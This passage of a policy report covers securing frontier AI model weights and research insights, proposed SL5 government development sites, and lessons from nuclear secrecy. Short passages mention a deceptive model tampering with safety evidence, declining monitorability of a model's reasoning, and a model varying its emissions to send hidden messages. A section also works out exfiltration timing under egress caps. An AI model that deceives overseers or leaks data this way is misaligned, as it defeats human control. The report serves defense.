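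OpenAI has given a clear answer for cyberattack. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in a coming model, Astra. On September 1, *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

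So Google recommends little more than SL2, and Anthropic lists no threshold, for an ability that a company has publicly placed in its top category. Google wrote its framework before Astra. Google's bet on defenders may still turn out right, but it now needs evidence that people are fixing flaws about as fast as models can find them.

Automated research is harder to judge, partly because the companies measure different things. Anthropic's test for a dramatic acceleration is a doubled rate of overall AI progress, which means two years' progress in one. For example, if developers in a normal year triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods, effective scale, the product of the two, grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double speed, it grows 9 × 9 = 81 times. OpenAI's Critical threshold is five times the 2024 pace, which on the same hypothetical baseline would mean growth of 9^5,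 or about 59,000 times, so a company could pass Anthropic's threshold and still be far from OpenAI's.

AI can also contribute a lot to progress without raising the overall rate, if other sources of progress slow down as AI does more of the work. Anthropic considered this case in July, when it revised its definition for the second time in four months. It decided that a steady rate does not cross the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI, because AI's contribution may continue to do no more than offset the slowdown. Google's lower threshold also depends on the overall rate.

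The companies' own statements do not show how much AI contributes to their research progress. In August OpenAI cited "rapid progress in our internal research" as one reason for stronger safeguards, but did not say how much of that progress came from AI.

In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its research threshold as the company then defined it. Anthropic (2026) added on its policy's update page that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It has since released stronger models. Neither company's statement shows that full automation has arrived, but a substantial speed-up might have begun at some companies without being clearly visible in the overall rate of progress.

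### Protecting what researchers know

If the speed-up comes from whole systems and workflows, as Google expects, a thief will want the know-how as much as the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built their separate scale for this problem. Each of its five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) has an example of a suitable defense. Because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, a company starts with an appropriate level of weight security and adds to it.

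ISL1 and ISL2 are ordinary good practice, which most frontier developers may follow already. At ISL3, a company sorts its information by sensitivity, divides its networks, checks its suppliers and runs a program to detect malicious insiders, all of which a normal company can still do. ISL4 and ISL5 would change what it is like to work at the company, with measures such as isolated rooms shielded against stray electronic signals, staff vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communications. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies may be unable to carry out some of these measures without government help.

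Insights are harder to secure than weights because they are spread across a company's staff, files and conversations, while weights sit on servers that the company can lock down. The study lists 44 ways to obtain these insights, and its experts rated the ones that go through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. For example, a researcher can leak an idea by saying too much at a conference, which a firewall can't prevent.

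The main remedy is compartmentalization, which means giving each person and system only the information they need. This hampers research, because people get ideas from hearing about each other's work. It also restricts everyone who knows something valuable, whereas strict weight security can focus on the few people who handle the weights. A company that wants both ISL5 and a lively research culture will probably have to compromise on one of them.

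Using AI agents for research could make the recipe easier or harder to protect. If agents run most of the experiments, fewer people need to know the whole recipe, but the agents' logs, notes and code record it in a form that a thief can copy. Anthropic plans to keep complete logs of its critical AI development and search them for signs of spying or sabotage. This would help its defenders, but they would also have to protect the logs.

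### Noticing in time

OpenAI reached its August conclusion about Astra based on tests from the previous few days, and published it the next day. The company tightened its controls and paused the internal work that did not meet them. This was a reasonable response, but by then model weights worth stealing were already on its servers. A company can add guards and encryption within weeks, but buildings, new chips and vetted staff take much longer, so a company that waits for a test result before starting on SL5 will be years late.

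Some definitions make the delay worse. Google's lower research threshold applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", which a company can establish only afterwards. To gain time, Google sets "alert thresholds" that a model should reach before the real one. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, goes further by having the developer estimate when its models will reach the next tier and run quick tests each time effective computing power doubles. It also requires protection at SL3 before the company develops a model that can carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself at a competitive cost. Security then depends on a forecast, which can be wrong in either direction. A company might spend heavily on security for a threshold that its models don't reach for years.

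Tests can also understate what a model can do. A model often does much better if testers let it reason step by step, or if they sample many answers and keep the best one. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out such basic techniques, though it thought the effect was probably small. Someone who stole the weights would have unlimited time to try them all. Google makes an exception for AI research. It doubts that anyone else would work harder than it does to get the most out of a model in that area, so it counts its own record of progress as evidence.

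Testers also cannot assume that a capable model will cooperate. Anthropic expects that, by the time AI does much of the research behind a safety assessment, a deceptive model might tamper with the evidence, and it calls for very high standards of proof at that point. Reading a model's written reasoning is one way to catch this, but InfoQ reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how well people can monitor Astra this way.

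METR's draft proposes a more exact threshold, under which a model reaches the cyber tier when it solves, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Two laboratories could run that test and compare results, which would be hard with a phrase like "substantially accelerating". But the challenges only approximate attacks on real companies, and developers can train their models to do well on them. Anthropic, by contrast, now asks for a written argument about risk instead of fixed lists of controls. This suits a fast-moving subject but gives an outside inspector less to check, and Anthropic itself thinks third parties should eventually judge such arguments.

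### When anyone can download a similar model

Securing a model achieves little if people can download an equally capable one. The European code, as METR interprets it, therefore exempts a model from the duty of strong security if its abilities are inferior to those of at least one model with public weights. Google likewise says it may lower a recommended security level if other public models have similar abilities and weaker protection, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

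A related problem is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. The developer can do this as a paying customer without access to the weights, so locked rooms and vetted custodians don't prevent it. Anthropic dropped distillation from its ASL-2 security standard in 2024 because the models under that standard were not yet dangerous enough, but said it remained a concern for stronger ones. A company can make distillation harder by watching for suspicious accounts, or rule out distillation by customers by keeping the model for internal use.

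How much all this weakens the case for high security depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. The best open models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind. For help with a known weapon, a delay of a few months gives some time to prepare but little else. For automated research, the same delay could matter far more. On the invented baseline above, effective scale grows ninefold a year, so a rival six months behind has a third of the leader's. If the leader's progress doubles in speed and the rival stays six months behind on the same path, the gap becomes ninefold. Security would then be pointless for capabilities that open models already have, but the newest model would be more worth stealing.

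That calculation assumes the rival does not publish something better first and the leader's methods stay secret. It also covers only theft. A company whose model is no better than one available as a free download can still lose months of work to a saboteur, and its customers can still receive a model that has been tampered with.

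## What would a secure government development environment look like?

A secure government development environment is a proposed site, owned or approved by a state, where companies would train and run the most capable models under protection against the strongest foreign intelligence services. None is publicly known to exist. A government could have built one in secret, but a data center big enough for frontier training can draw as much power as a city and would be hard to hide.

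Most of the detail comes from two proposals. A 2025 plan by Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, describes how the US government could build such a site. Nevo wrote it for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues describes what would go on inside. They wrote it for private companies, but a government site would face the same attackers and could use the same design.

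### Building it in stages

Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against a top state's highest-priority operations, and that one was unlikely to appear without government support. In Nevo's view, companies spend too little on security because they bear only part of the harm from a breach. If a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the developer's peacetime profits don't suffer. A company also risks falling behind if it spends heavily on security and its competitors don't.

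Nevo would start with a feasibility study by the Defense and Energy Departments and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office. They would look for existing buildings worth converting, write construction requirements, and work out the legal authority for the site and how to run it.

The agencies would then build small prototypes that run finished models but do not train new ones. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it and doesn't require a huge supply of outside data, so problems would be easier to discover at this stage. Agencies could use the prototypes for sensitive work in the meantime. A prototype could also house a model that turns out, after training, to need much stronger protection, as OpenAI's Astra did. Moving the weights there would protect them from then on, though it would not undo an earlier theft.

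If the prototypes worked, the Defense or Energy Department would lead construction of full SL5 sites, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as it does with the contractor-run national laboratories.

Nevo presents this program as a way for the country to develop the means to reach SL5 quickly and decide later whether to use them, so the program would not in itself slow anyone down. This approach works well for research on chips and software, and fairly well for a prototype. It works less well for a full site, because keeping one equipped but unused is expensive when AI chips go out of date within a few years.

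### Inside the fence

Thiergart and colleagues divide the site into Red Zones and Black Zones, terms they take from the rules for SCIFs. Any computer or terminal that can reach the protected models or secrets must be in a Red Zone. A Black Zone has no network path to them, even if it is in the same building, so a company could put its sales staff there.

A Red Zone is a continuous shell of walls, floor and ceiling that muffles speech. It has no windows unless safety rules require them. People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind an authorized person. Phones, cameras, microphones and wireless devices stay outside, and every machine inside uses wired connections.

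A skilled listener can also learn about what electronics are computing from the faint radio waves they give off and small changes in the power they draw. Red Zones therefore have radio shielding and their own filtered power. Racks that process the protected models get a second layer of shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, although Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled whether the racks need that much. This layer also guards against the possibility that an advanced model might vary its own emissions to send a hidden message.

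The site's network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can still link several buildings, including a research office in San Francisco, over encrypted lines. The network contains weight enclaves, which are smaller networks that hold only the model weights and the software that needs access to them. Researchers can send questions into an enclave and get answers back while the weights stay inside.

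### One model's path through the site

Thiergart and colleagues give every job on the site to the company training the model. Nevo would have the Defense Department handle physical security and the intelligence agencies handle counterintelligence. Together, the two proposals give a rough idea of who would do what, though neither contains a staff list.

The company's data engineers gather text, code and images outside the secure environment and deliver them to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Programs there search for poisoned examples and other content designed to corrupt a model. They let through what looks clean and quarantine the rest for the company's reviewers. Government analysts could tell the reviewers what foreign poisoning attempts look like, but would otherwise have little to do at this stage.

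The reviewers would have a lot to read. Suppose, for illustration, that the training data contains 20 trillion tokens and the screening programs flag one in 10,000. The reviewers would then have about 1.5 billion words to read. At 250 words a minute, that would take 100,000 hours, or a year's work for 50 people. Thiergart and colleagues would let the company check a sample instead of everything. They also want it to record which version of the screening program examined which data, so that it can rescreen old data when the programs improve.

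Company engineers write and try out the training code on the wider network, where unreviewed code is allowed to run on confined machines. Before the code can enter an enclave, the company must test it and sign it cryptographically, and the chips cannot run unsigned code. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave. An engineer who notices a bug during training must fix it outside and send the new version through testing and signing.

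Training then takes weeks or months. Hardware in large AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST. The system regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the partly trained model, so that training doesn't have to start again after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and that existing standards don't protect it well enough. Company technicians would replace broken parts, always with two authorized people present, and government guards would check what the technicians carry out.

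The two proposals are least compatible on research access. Nevo told AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most work at AI companies does not require direct access to the full weights, and that only small groups would have to work in extreme isolation. Thiergart and colleagues put every terminal on the protected network in a Red Zone, where everyone below the top vetting tier needs an escort. If 300 company researchers use the model and one escort can watch ten of them, the site needs 30 top-tier staff on duty just to escort them, each of whom is another person a foreign intelligence service could recruit.

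They disagree partly because they want to protect different things. If a site has to protect only the model weights, and not algorithmic insights, most researchers can work in ordinary offices and use the model through a narrow interface. Thiergart and colleagues allow for this by making the exact building rules depend on whether the company is worried only about theft of the weights or also about sabotage and stolen know-how.

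After training, company staff test what the model can do, and government testers could join them at the same terminals. Government staff would have a larger role in testing the site's security. Nevo wants the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA to attack the site every three months, using unpublished software flaws, physical break-ins and the passwords of real insiders.

Research results and answers can leave the enclave through a monitored gateway. The network has no outside connection, so taking them off the site is a separate step. An employee would presumably carry them out on a drive after somebody has checked it. Moving the weights requires two people's approval. If the rules at a government site required one of the two to be an official, that rule alone would let the agency block any release of the model by withholding approval, which would change its role from securing development to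 directing it.

### The cap on outgoing data

Model weights are much larger than the answers people need from a model. Thiergart and colleagues use this difference as a last line of defense. Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave, so even a thief who has taken over the software and escaped all monitoring cannot get the weights out quickly. Guo and Tomlinson also mention limiting the speed of the gateways at high-security data centers.

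A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits (1.25 gigabytes) a second can copy it in about 27 minutes. At 1 megabyte a second, the same copy takes about 23 days. A thief willing to accept a somewhat worse model could cut either time to a quarter by first rounding each parameter to half a byte.

| Speed limit | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time for the rounded copy | Text that fits, at about 4 bytes a token |
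|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 310 million tokens a second |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 6 days | 250,000 tokens a second |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 7.6 months | 8 weeks | 25,000 tokens a second |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 6.3 years | 1.6 years | 2,500 tokens a second |

Twenty-three days is a short time for an attacker prepared to spend years on one operation. The cap of 1 megabyte a second mainly gives the defenders time. If a thief uses all of it, no capacity is left for legitimate answers, and researchers will soon complain. Using only 1% to stay hidden would stretch the theft to more than six years, by which time the model would be worth little. The company therefore also has to count the data going out and investigate when the total doesn't match what people asked for.

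A lower cap is safer but hinders research, especially research by AI agents. If 10,000 agents each write 50 tokens a second, they produce about 2 megabytes a second, twice what the middle cap allows. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written reasoning before the answer leaves the enclave, combining results inside the enclave, or sending out only a plan for weaker models to carry out. If 90% of the text is reasoning, removing it cuts the flow to 0.2 megabytes a second. Anyone monitoring that reasoning must then do so inside the enclave.

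Thiergart and colleagues have not chosen a figure. The right figure depends on the model's size, and the method fails if a very capable model turns out to be small. It also does not protect algorithmic insights, because a document describing a new training method might be only 100 kilobytes and would take a tenth of a second to send out.

### Why the cap favors one big site

Companies can spread the training of one model over several data centers, which lets them use whatever chips and power they have. In the simplest version, each site trains a copy of the model on different data, and the sites keep combining the changes so that the copies stay identical. One set of changes is about as large as the model. For the trillion-parameter model, each exchange is 2 terabytes, and a training run may involve many thousands of exchanges.

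Under the 1-megabyte cap, one exchange would take 23 days. The draft standard also forbids direct network connections between enclaves, so staff would have to carry the changes between sites on encrypted drives. With one delivery a day, a 100-day training run would have 100 exchanges, too few for ordinary training methods to work.

Thiergart and colleagues mention one speculative way around this, which is to use reinforcement learning and exchange drives between sites daily. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Each site could run its own attempts during the day, and the sites could combine the results overnight. They don't know whether this would produce as good a model, and they ask for other ideas.

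The rule does address a real weakness. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, the NIST draft warns that training across data centers relies on public high-speed networks, where attackers can intercept or alter the traffic. The safest alternative is to put all the chips in one place, but that requires an enormous power supply and gives saboteurs a single target. A site designed purely to prevent theft could therefore be easier to disable.

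### Costs and unsolved problems

Nevo's estimate of tens of billions of dollars may be too low for a site that can train the very largest models. One privately funded campus announced in July 2026 will cost more than $100 billion, and it is not designed for SL5. Most of the cost of such a site is chips, power and buildings, which a company would have to pay for anyway. Neither Nevo nor Thiergart and colleagues estimate how much the security alone would add.

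Current chips would remain a security problem even with unlimited funding. They rely on the host computer, and the draft standard notes that they can't stop an attacker from combining permitted operations into a forbidden one. For example, a sequence of operations could slowly copy out data even if each one is harmless by itself and correctly signed. In a research design called Ascend-CC, the chip also checks the order of operations. A company could instead group operations into larger blocks and verify each block as a whole, which takes more engineering but doesn't require the chipmaker's help. The government also has some protective technology that it has been reluctant to share with industry but might be more willing to use at a site it owns.

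Poisoned data may be even harder to catch, because a good attack looks like ordinary text and passes through the staging area without reaching the human reviewers, whether or not the state owns the building.

The design can't accommodate outside customers, because the protected network has no publicly accessible parts. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to put a model online and be sure that nobody can extract its secrets, including the weights. Researchers have already recovered pieces of an OpenAI model by sending it questions. The cap would also be a problem, because if 100 million people a day each receive 2,000 tokens, the average flow is about 9 megabytes a second, fast enough for the full weights to leave in two and a half days.

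A company could train at the secure site and copy the model to ordinary data centers to serve customers, but thieves would then target those data centers. It could instead keep its strongest model at the secure site and sell a weaker one. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from their use in the company's own research, in which case selling a weaker model might cost little. A company that relies on sales of its best model to pay for the next one would find this much harder to accept.

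Staffing could decide whether anyone wants to use the site. AI Frontiers reports that, by some counts, nearly half of top AI researchers come from China, and a government-owned site would probably apply government rules about foreign staff. Thiergart and colleagues haven't worked out equivalent checks for non-citizens or offices abroad. Location also matters. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would "go work at a startup". Remote Red Zones in cities would help, but they would add more buildings to guard.

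Research would also be slower. People would have to leave their phones at the door, wait for code to pass its tests, and work without live internet access. OpenAI's frontier training already runs without it. The Task Force's mock SL5 data centers could provide the first good measurement of the delay.

### What the US government has built or funded

The White House called for something similar in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to Morgan Lewis' *America's AI Action Plan Encourages Reforms for Rapid Data Center Buildout* (2025), the plan proposed high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies, with technical standards from NIST, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* quotes the requirement that facilities be "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state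 actors", which is close to RAND's description of SL5. However, the proposal does not offer companies a place to develop their next models.

Guo and Tomlinson's draft standards, published for comment in July 2026, cover only the computing environment. They leave the buildings, power and cooling equipment, supply chain and staff to related work, so they omit much of what separates SL5 from good commercial practice. They are voluntary for companies, though according to the Wiley note, agencies may later write them into contracts. Lawfare reports that Congress also used the defense act for fiscal year 2026 to order security standards for the AI that the Pentagon buys and to direct the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by states.

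In June 2026 the White House gave officials 90 days to draw up a roadmap for computing facilities with "appropriate high security requirements" and a range for testing AI in national security work. The roadmap was due in September, and the order does not require anyone to publish it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the facilities as places to "run future AI systems at scale". That sounds more like a larger version of Nevo's prototype than a training site.

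Any construction would need funding from Congress. The Pentagon requested $4.2 billion for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure" in fiscal year 2027, after receiving nothing under that heading in the previous two years, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*. All of it would come through reconciliation, a special budget procedure, rather than the annual defense budget. If Congress approved the full amount and the Pentagon spent it all on secure data centers, it would, by Nevo's estimate, pay for a substantial prototype but not a full site.

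Members of Congress have proposed going further. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would create a program to prototype data centers that can withstand attacks by states, including secure clusters used only to run models. This closely resembles Nevo's middle stage. Another proposed amendment from the same week covers work on highly advanced AI in a secure environment, including the project's size, location, staff, counterintelligence and chain of command.

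The Department of Energy has made more progress on actual computers. Its Genesis Mission combines AI with the department's supercomputers and data to speed up scientific research. The department is also working with NVIDIA and Oracle on two systems at Argonne National Laboratory, Equinox with 10,000 chips and Solstice with 100,000. In *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, the department promises to connect them "seamlessly" to its scientific instruments and data across the country. These connections make sense for science, but they are nearly the opposite of an air gap.

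The department's research plans do include security. FedScoop reports that one of the Genesis Mission's 26 challenges concerns data center technology that can grow while remaining secure. Cybersecurity is also one of six research areas at Oak Ridge National Laboratory's new data center institute, according to ExecutiveGov's *ORNL Establishes Next Generation Data Centers Institute to Tackle AI Energy Demands*. Most of the others concern energy and cooling.

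The government is also offering companies land at its nuclear sites. In July 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (2026) chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data center at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The same month, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) announced a $100 billion private data center campus on the department's site in Paducah, Kentucky. The builders expect to finish it in 2031, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Private-sector data center plans advance for Paducah and Savannah River sites*. That is two or three years after the SL5 Task Force wants companies to be ready.

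These projects could supply the land and power that a single large site needs, but building on federal land near a nuclear site doesn't by itself protect a data center from spies. Shielding and sealed rooms are much easier to include during construction than to add later. NNSA had not signed a final lease when it announced its choice, so it could still have asked for a building that a later government could upgrade to SL5.

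## How did states control nuclear technology?

People who want the state to secure or run AI development most often compare it with nuclear technology. The United States has controlled nuclear technology in three different ways. The army built the first bombs in secret during the Second World War. A civilian agency then held a legal monopoly on almost everything nuclear. Since 1954 the law has let private companies own reactors under license, while weapons work has stayed with the state. Most proposals for AI security would require something closer to the rules for private reactors than to the more famous wartime project.

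### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project began in 1942, after scientists warned that Germany might be building an atomic bomb. President Roosevelt gave tentative approval that January and final approval in December, and the Army Corps of Engineers took charge. The army put its design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Because nobody knew which of two bomb fuels would be practical, it produced both, enriching uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and making plutonium at Hanford, Washington. The project cost $2.2 billion, about 15 times the original estimate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*.

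Private organizations did much of the work, but the state set the goal, paid for everything and owned the result. The chemical company DuPont built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the University of California managed Los Alamos.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted people to know only what their own jobs required. Most of the more than 100,000 workers did not know they were helping to make a bomb. Congress knew little more. The Secretary of War discouraged members from asking questions or visiting the sites, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the project what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a "blank check" without knowing what it was for. Despite this secrecy, Soviet intelligence knew much more about the project than Congress did.

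### What the spies took

The Manhattan Project had armed guards, censored mail, remote sites and government background checks. At least three people at Los Alamos still passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and committed Communist who had fled Nazi Germany, arrived with the British team. The Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was safe. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, feared an American monopoly on the bomb. David Greenglass, an army machinist, sketched parts of the explosive system.

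Fuchs did the most damage. In June 1945, a month before the first test, he gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, including its dimensions and how explosives would crush its core. Hall had independently reported on the same method, so Soviet scientists could check one account against the other. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

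The CIA had thought the first Soviet atomic test would most likely come in mid-1953. Espionage only partly explains why it came earlier. In 1951 a congressional committee estimated that the spies had advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months, and historians mostly put the gain at one or two years. The Soviet Union also had capable physicists, and its main shortage was uranium. Soviet teams found more than 100 tons of uranium compounds in occupied Germany, which one participant said saved about another year.

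Fuchs and Hall both volunteered, so Moscow needed few resources to recruit them. A scale like RAND's, which ranks attackers by their resources, can make such an operation look harder than it was. The damage also depended on how Los Alamos worked. Its scientific director, Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded Groves that the scientists would solve problems faster if they could talk to each other, and he held regular meetings on the whole project. He was probably right about the speed, but the Manhattan Project gave up some security at its most important site. AI companies that consider compartmentalizing their research face the same choice between speed and security.

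Catching the spies took years. Fuchs confessed in 1950, after American codebreakers had read old Soviet telegrams. The telegrams also pointed to Hall, but the FBI could not use them in court without revealing that it had them, and he was never charged.

### Secret from the moment of creation

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the Manhattan Project's work to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The Act made the state the only lawful owner of plutonium, enriched uranium, and the plants that produced them in quantity. It also required the FBI to investigate anyone who would have access to atomic secrets.

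The 1946 act also made some information secret automatically. Ordinary government information becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it, but under the act, information about making nuclear weapons or their fuel was "restricted data" from the moment anyone thought of it, even a private citizen working alone. Lawyers call this "born secret". The rule survives, but courts have seldom seriously tested it. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb whose author had never had access to classified documents. The government dropped the case six months later, after other publications had printed similar material, and no higher court ruled on whether the rule is constitutional.

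A born-secret rule would be the most direct way to protect algorithmic insights by law, but it would be far harder to enforce for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. In 1946, nearly everyone who knew how to build a bomb had worked for the US government or its allies. Today, thousands of people in many countries know how to train a large model, and much of what they know is in published papers.

The American nuclear monopoly did not last long. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off from American nuclear information, although British scientists had helped to build the bomb, and Britain tested its own in 1952. Secrecy also hid what the state did to its own citizens. In December 1949, operators at Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air in a military experiment, and people living downwind did not learn of it until 1986. The Atomic Energy Commission supervised itself,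 whereas a private company would have had a regulator.

### Private reactors under license

By the early 1950s the US government wanted civilian nuclear power and private money to pay for it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own and operate reactors with a license from the Atomic Energy Commission. The government kept the weapons program, and for another ten years it also owned the fuel, which it leased to the companies.

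Reactor licenses depend on national security and ownership as well as engineering. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination (FOCD) of Commercial Nuclear Power Plants*, the commission may not license a reactor if doing so would be "inimical to the common defense and security". The Atomic Energy Act also barred licenses for companies under foreign ownership or control, though Congress relaxed this for most allied countries in 2024. A similar condition for AI developers would require someone to decide how large a stake gives a foreign investor control.

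The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate it. Congress ended this conflict of interest in 1974 by splitting the commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing private plants, and the research and weapons work went to a separate agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy. Any agency that both funds AI development and inspects it would have the same conflict.

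### Who runs a nuclear laboratory

The wartime practice of hiring a university or company to manage a state site continued after the war. Most US nuclear laboratories are still government-owned and contractor-operated. At Los Alamos, the Department of Energy owns the land, the buildings and whatever the laboratory makes for the weapons program. The department and Congress decide what work to pay for. The contractor, a partnership that includes the University of California, hires the scientists and manages them day to day. It recovers its costs and earns a fee that depends partly on the department's yearly assessment.

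| Arrangement | Who owns the site and its product | Who sets the goals | Who manages daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | The state | The army and the president | Companies and universities, under army supervision |
| Nuclear weapons laboratory today | The state | The Department of Energy and Congress | A contractor |
| Private nuclear plant | A company | The company, within its license | The company |
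| Leading AI developer today | A company | The company | The company |

This arrangement lets the state draw on scientists who would not want to be civil servants, and pay them more than civil service scales allow. It has not guaranteed good security. In 2000, two hard drives containing nuclear weapons data disappeared from a vault at Los Alamos and turned up behind a photocopier. After this and other lapses, the department invited competing bids for a contract that the University of California had held since 1943. A new partnership, which again included the university, took over in 2006, and most of the staff stayed. Replacing the contractor is the state's strongest sanction, but it takes years and changes less than expected.

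State ownership of the product may be the hardest part of the nuclear model to apply to AI. The contractor that runs Los Alamos gives up little by leaving warheads to the state, because they have no commercial customers. But an AI company's model is most of what it has to sell. A contract for a secure government development environment would have to settle who owns the model's weights, and a company might well decline to take part unless it kept them.

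### Guarding a private plant

The rules for commercial nuclear plants are the closest thing to a legally required security level. Like RAND's levels, they start by describing an attacker. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* defines the "design basis threat" as the most severe attack that a plant's own guards must be able to repel. The public version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, describes attackers with military training who are willing to die and know which equipment to destroy. They may have automatic weapons, explosives, vehicle bombs and help from someone inside the plant, and they may also launch cyberattacks. The exact number of attackers is secret.

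Nuclear plants do not have to defend against every attacker. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule *§ 50.13 Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), an owner need not protect a reactor against an attack by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". Officials wrote this exemption with a possible Cuban attack on a Florida plant in mind, according to *Nuclear Power*, a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC did not use the exemption to excuse plants from defending against terrorists, but it concluded that private guards cannot reasonably be expected to defeat every threat, such as an attack from the air. In 2007, according to GAO, the NRC clarified that the exemption concerns attacks that typically only foreign states could carry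 out.

RAND puts well-funded terrorists at OC3, so nuclear law requires private companies to provide something like SL3 and deliberately leaves defense against hostile states to the government. A legal minimum around SL3 for AI companies, with the state responsible for defending against more capable attackers, would follow this precedent much more closely than a law requiring companies to reach SL5 by themselves.

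However, leaving defense against hostile states to the government works only if the government provides that defense. A foreign army would have to get past the US military to reach a reactor in Florida, but a foreign hacker can attack a company's network at any time without meeting any government defenses.

### Mock attacks and background checks

The NRC has tested plants with mock attacks since 1991. GAO found in 2003 that the early tests were unrealistic because plants put more guards on duty than on a normal day, the attackers had no training in terrorist tactics, and some of the weapons were rubber guns. Federal law also generally barred plant guards from carrying automatic weapons, though terrorists would probably have them. Companies could not solve this problem by spending more, but in 2005 Congress let the NRC authorize exceptions to the ban.

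The tests then improved. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* describes the system in place by 2004. A team trained to NRC standards and separate from the plant's guards staged a mock attack on each plant every three years, instead of about every eight. Advisers from US Special Operations Command helped judge both sides.

An equivalent test for an AI company would be mostly digital and would take much longer. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes a government team that spent about eight months attacking a civilian agency's network as a foreign state would. Private testers usually stop after two or three months.

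Staff checks at nuclear plants combine the state's records with the company's judgment. The Code of Federal Regulations requires plants to have "high assurance" that people with unescorted access are trustworthy and reliable. The plant takes a worker's fingerprints, sends them to the FBI through the NRC, receives the FBI's records the same way, and decides whether to grant access. Under the Code's *§ 73.57 Requirements for criminal history records checks*, a plant cannot refuse access solely because of a dismissed charge or use the records to discriminate by national origin. It must show the worker the record before a final refusal and allow at least ten days to begin a challenge.

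AI companies could adopt this system fairly easily, and it would not require employees to be citizens or hold clearances. But it would do little against the attackers who matter at SL5, because most people who spy for a foreign service have no criminal record. The worker's right to see the record would also cause the same problem as California's disclosure rules, so counterintelligence checks would need weaker safeguards for workers.

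### Rules that loosen over time

How strict a security requirement is depends on the agency that sets it. In 2003, the NRC revised its definition of the attacker that private plants had to defend against. It generally demanded less of them than the Department of Energy demanded of its own sites, according to *Nuclear Power Plants*, another GAO report. The report also said that the way the NRC collected comments on the draft "created the appearance of industry influence". The NRC may have had good reasons to be more lenient, since the department's sites hold weapons material, but GAO objected that the commissioners had no stated criteria for what a private force could reasonably defeat.

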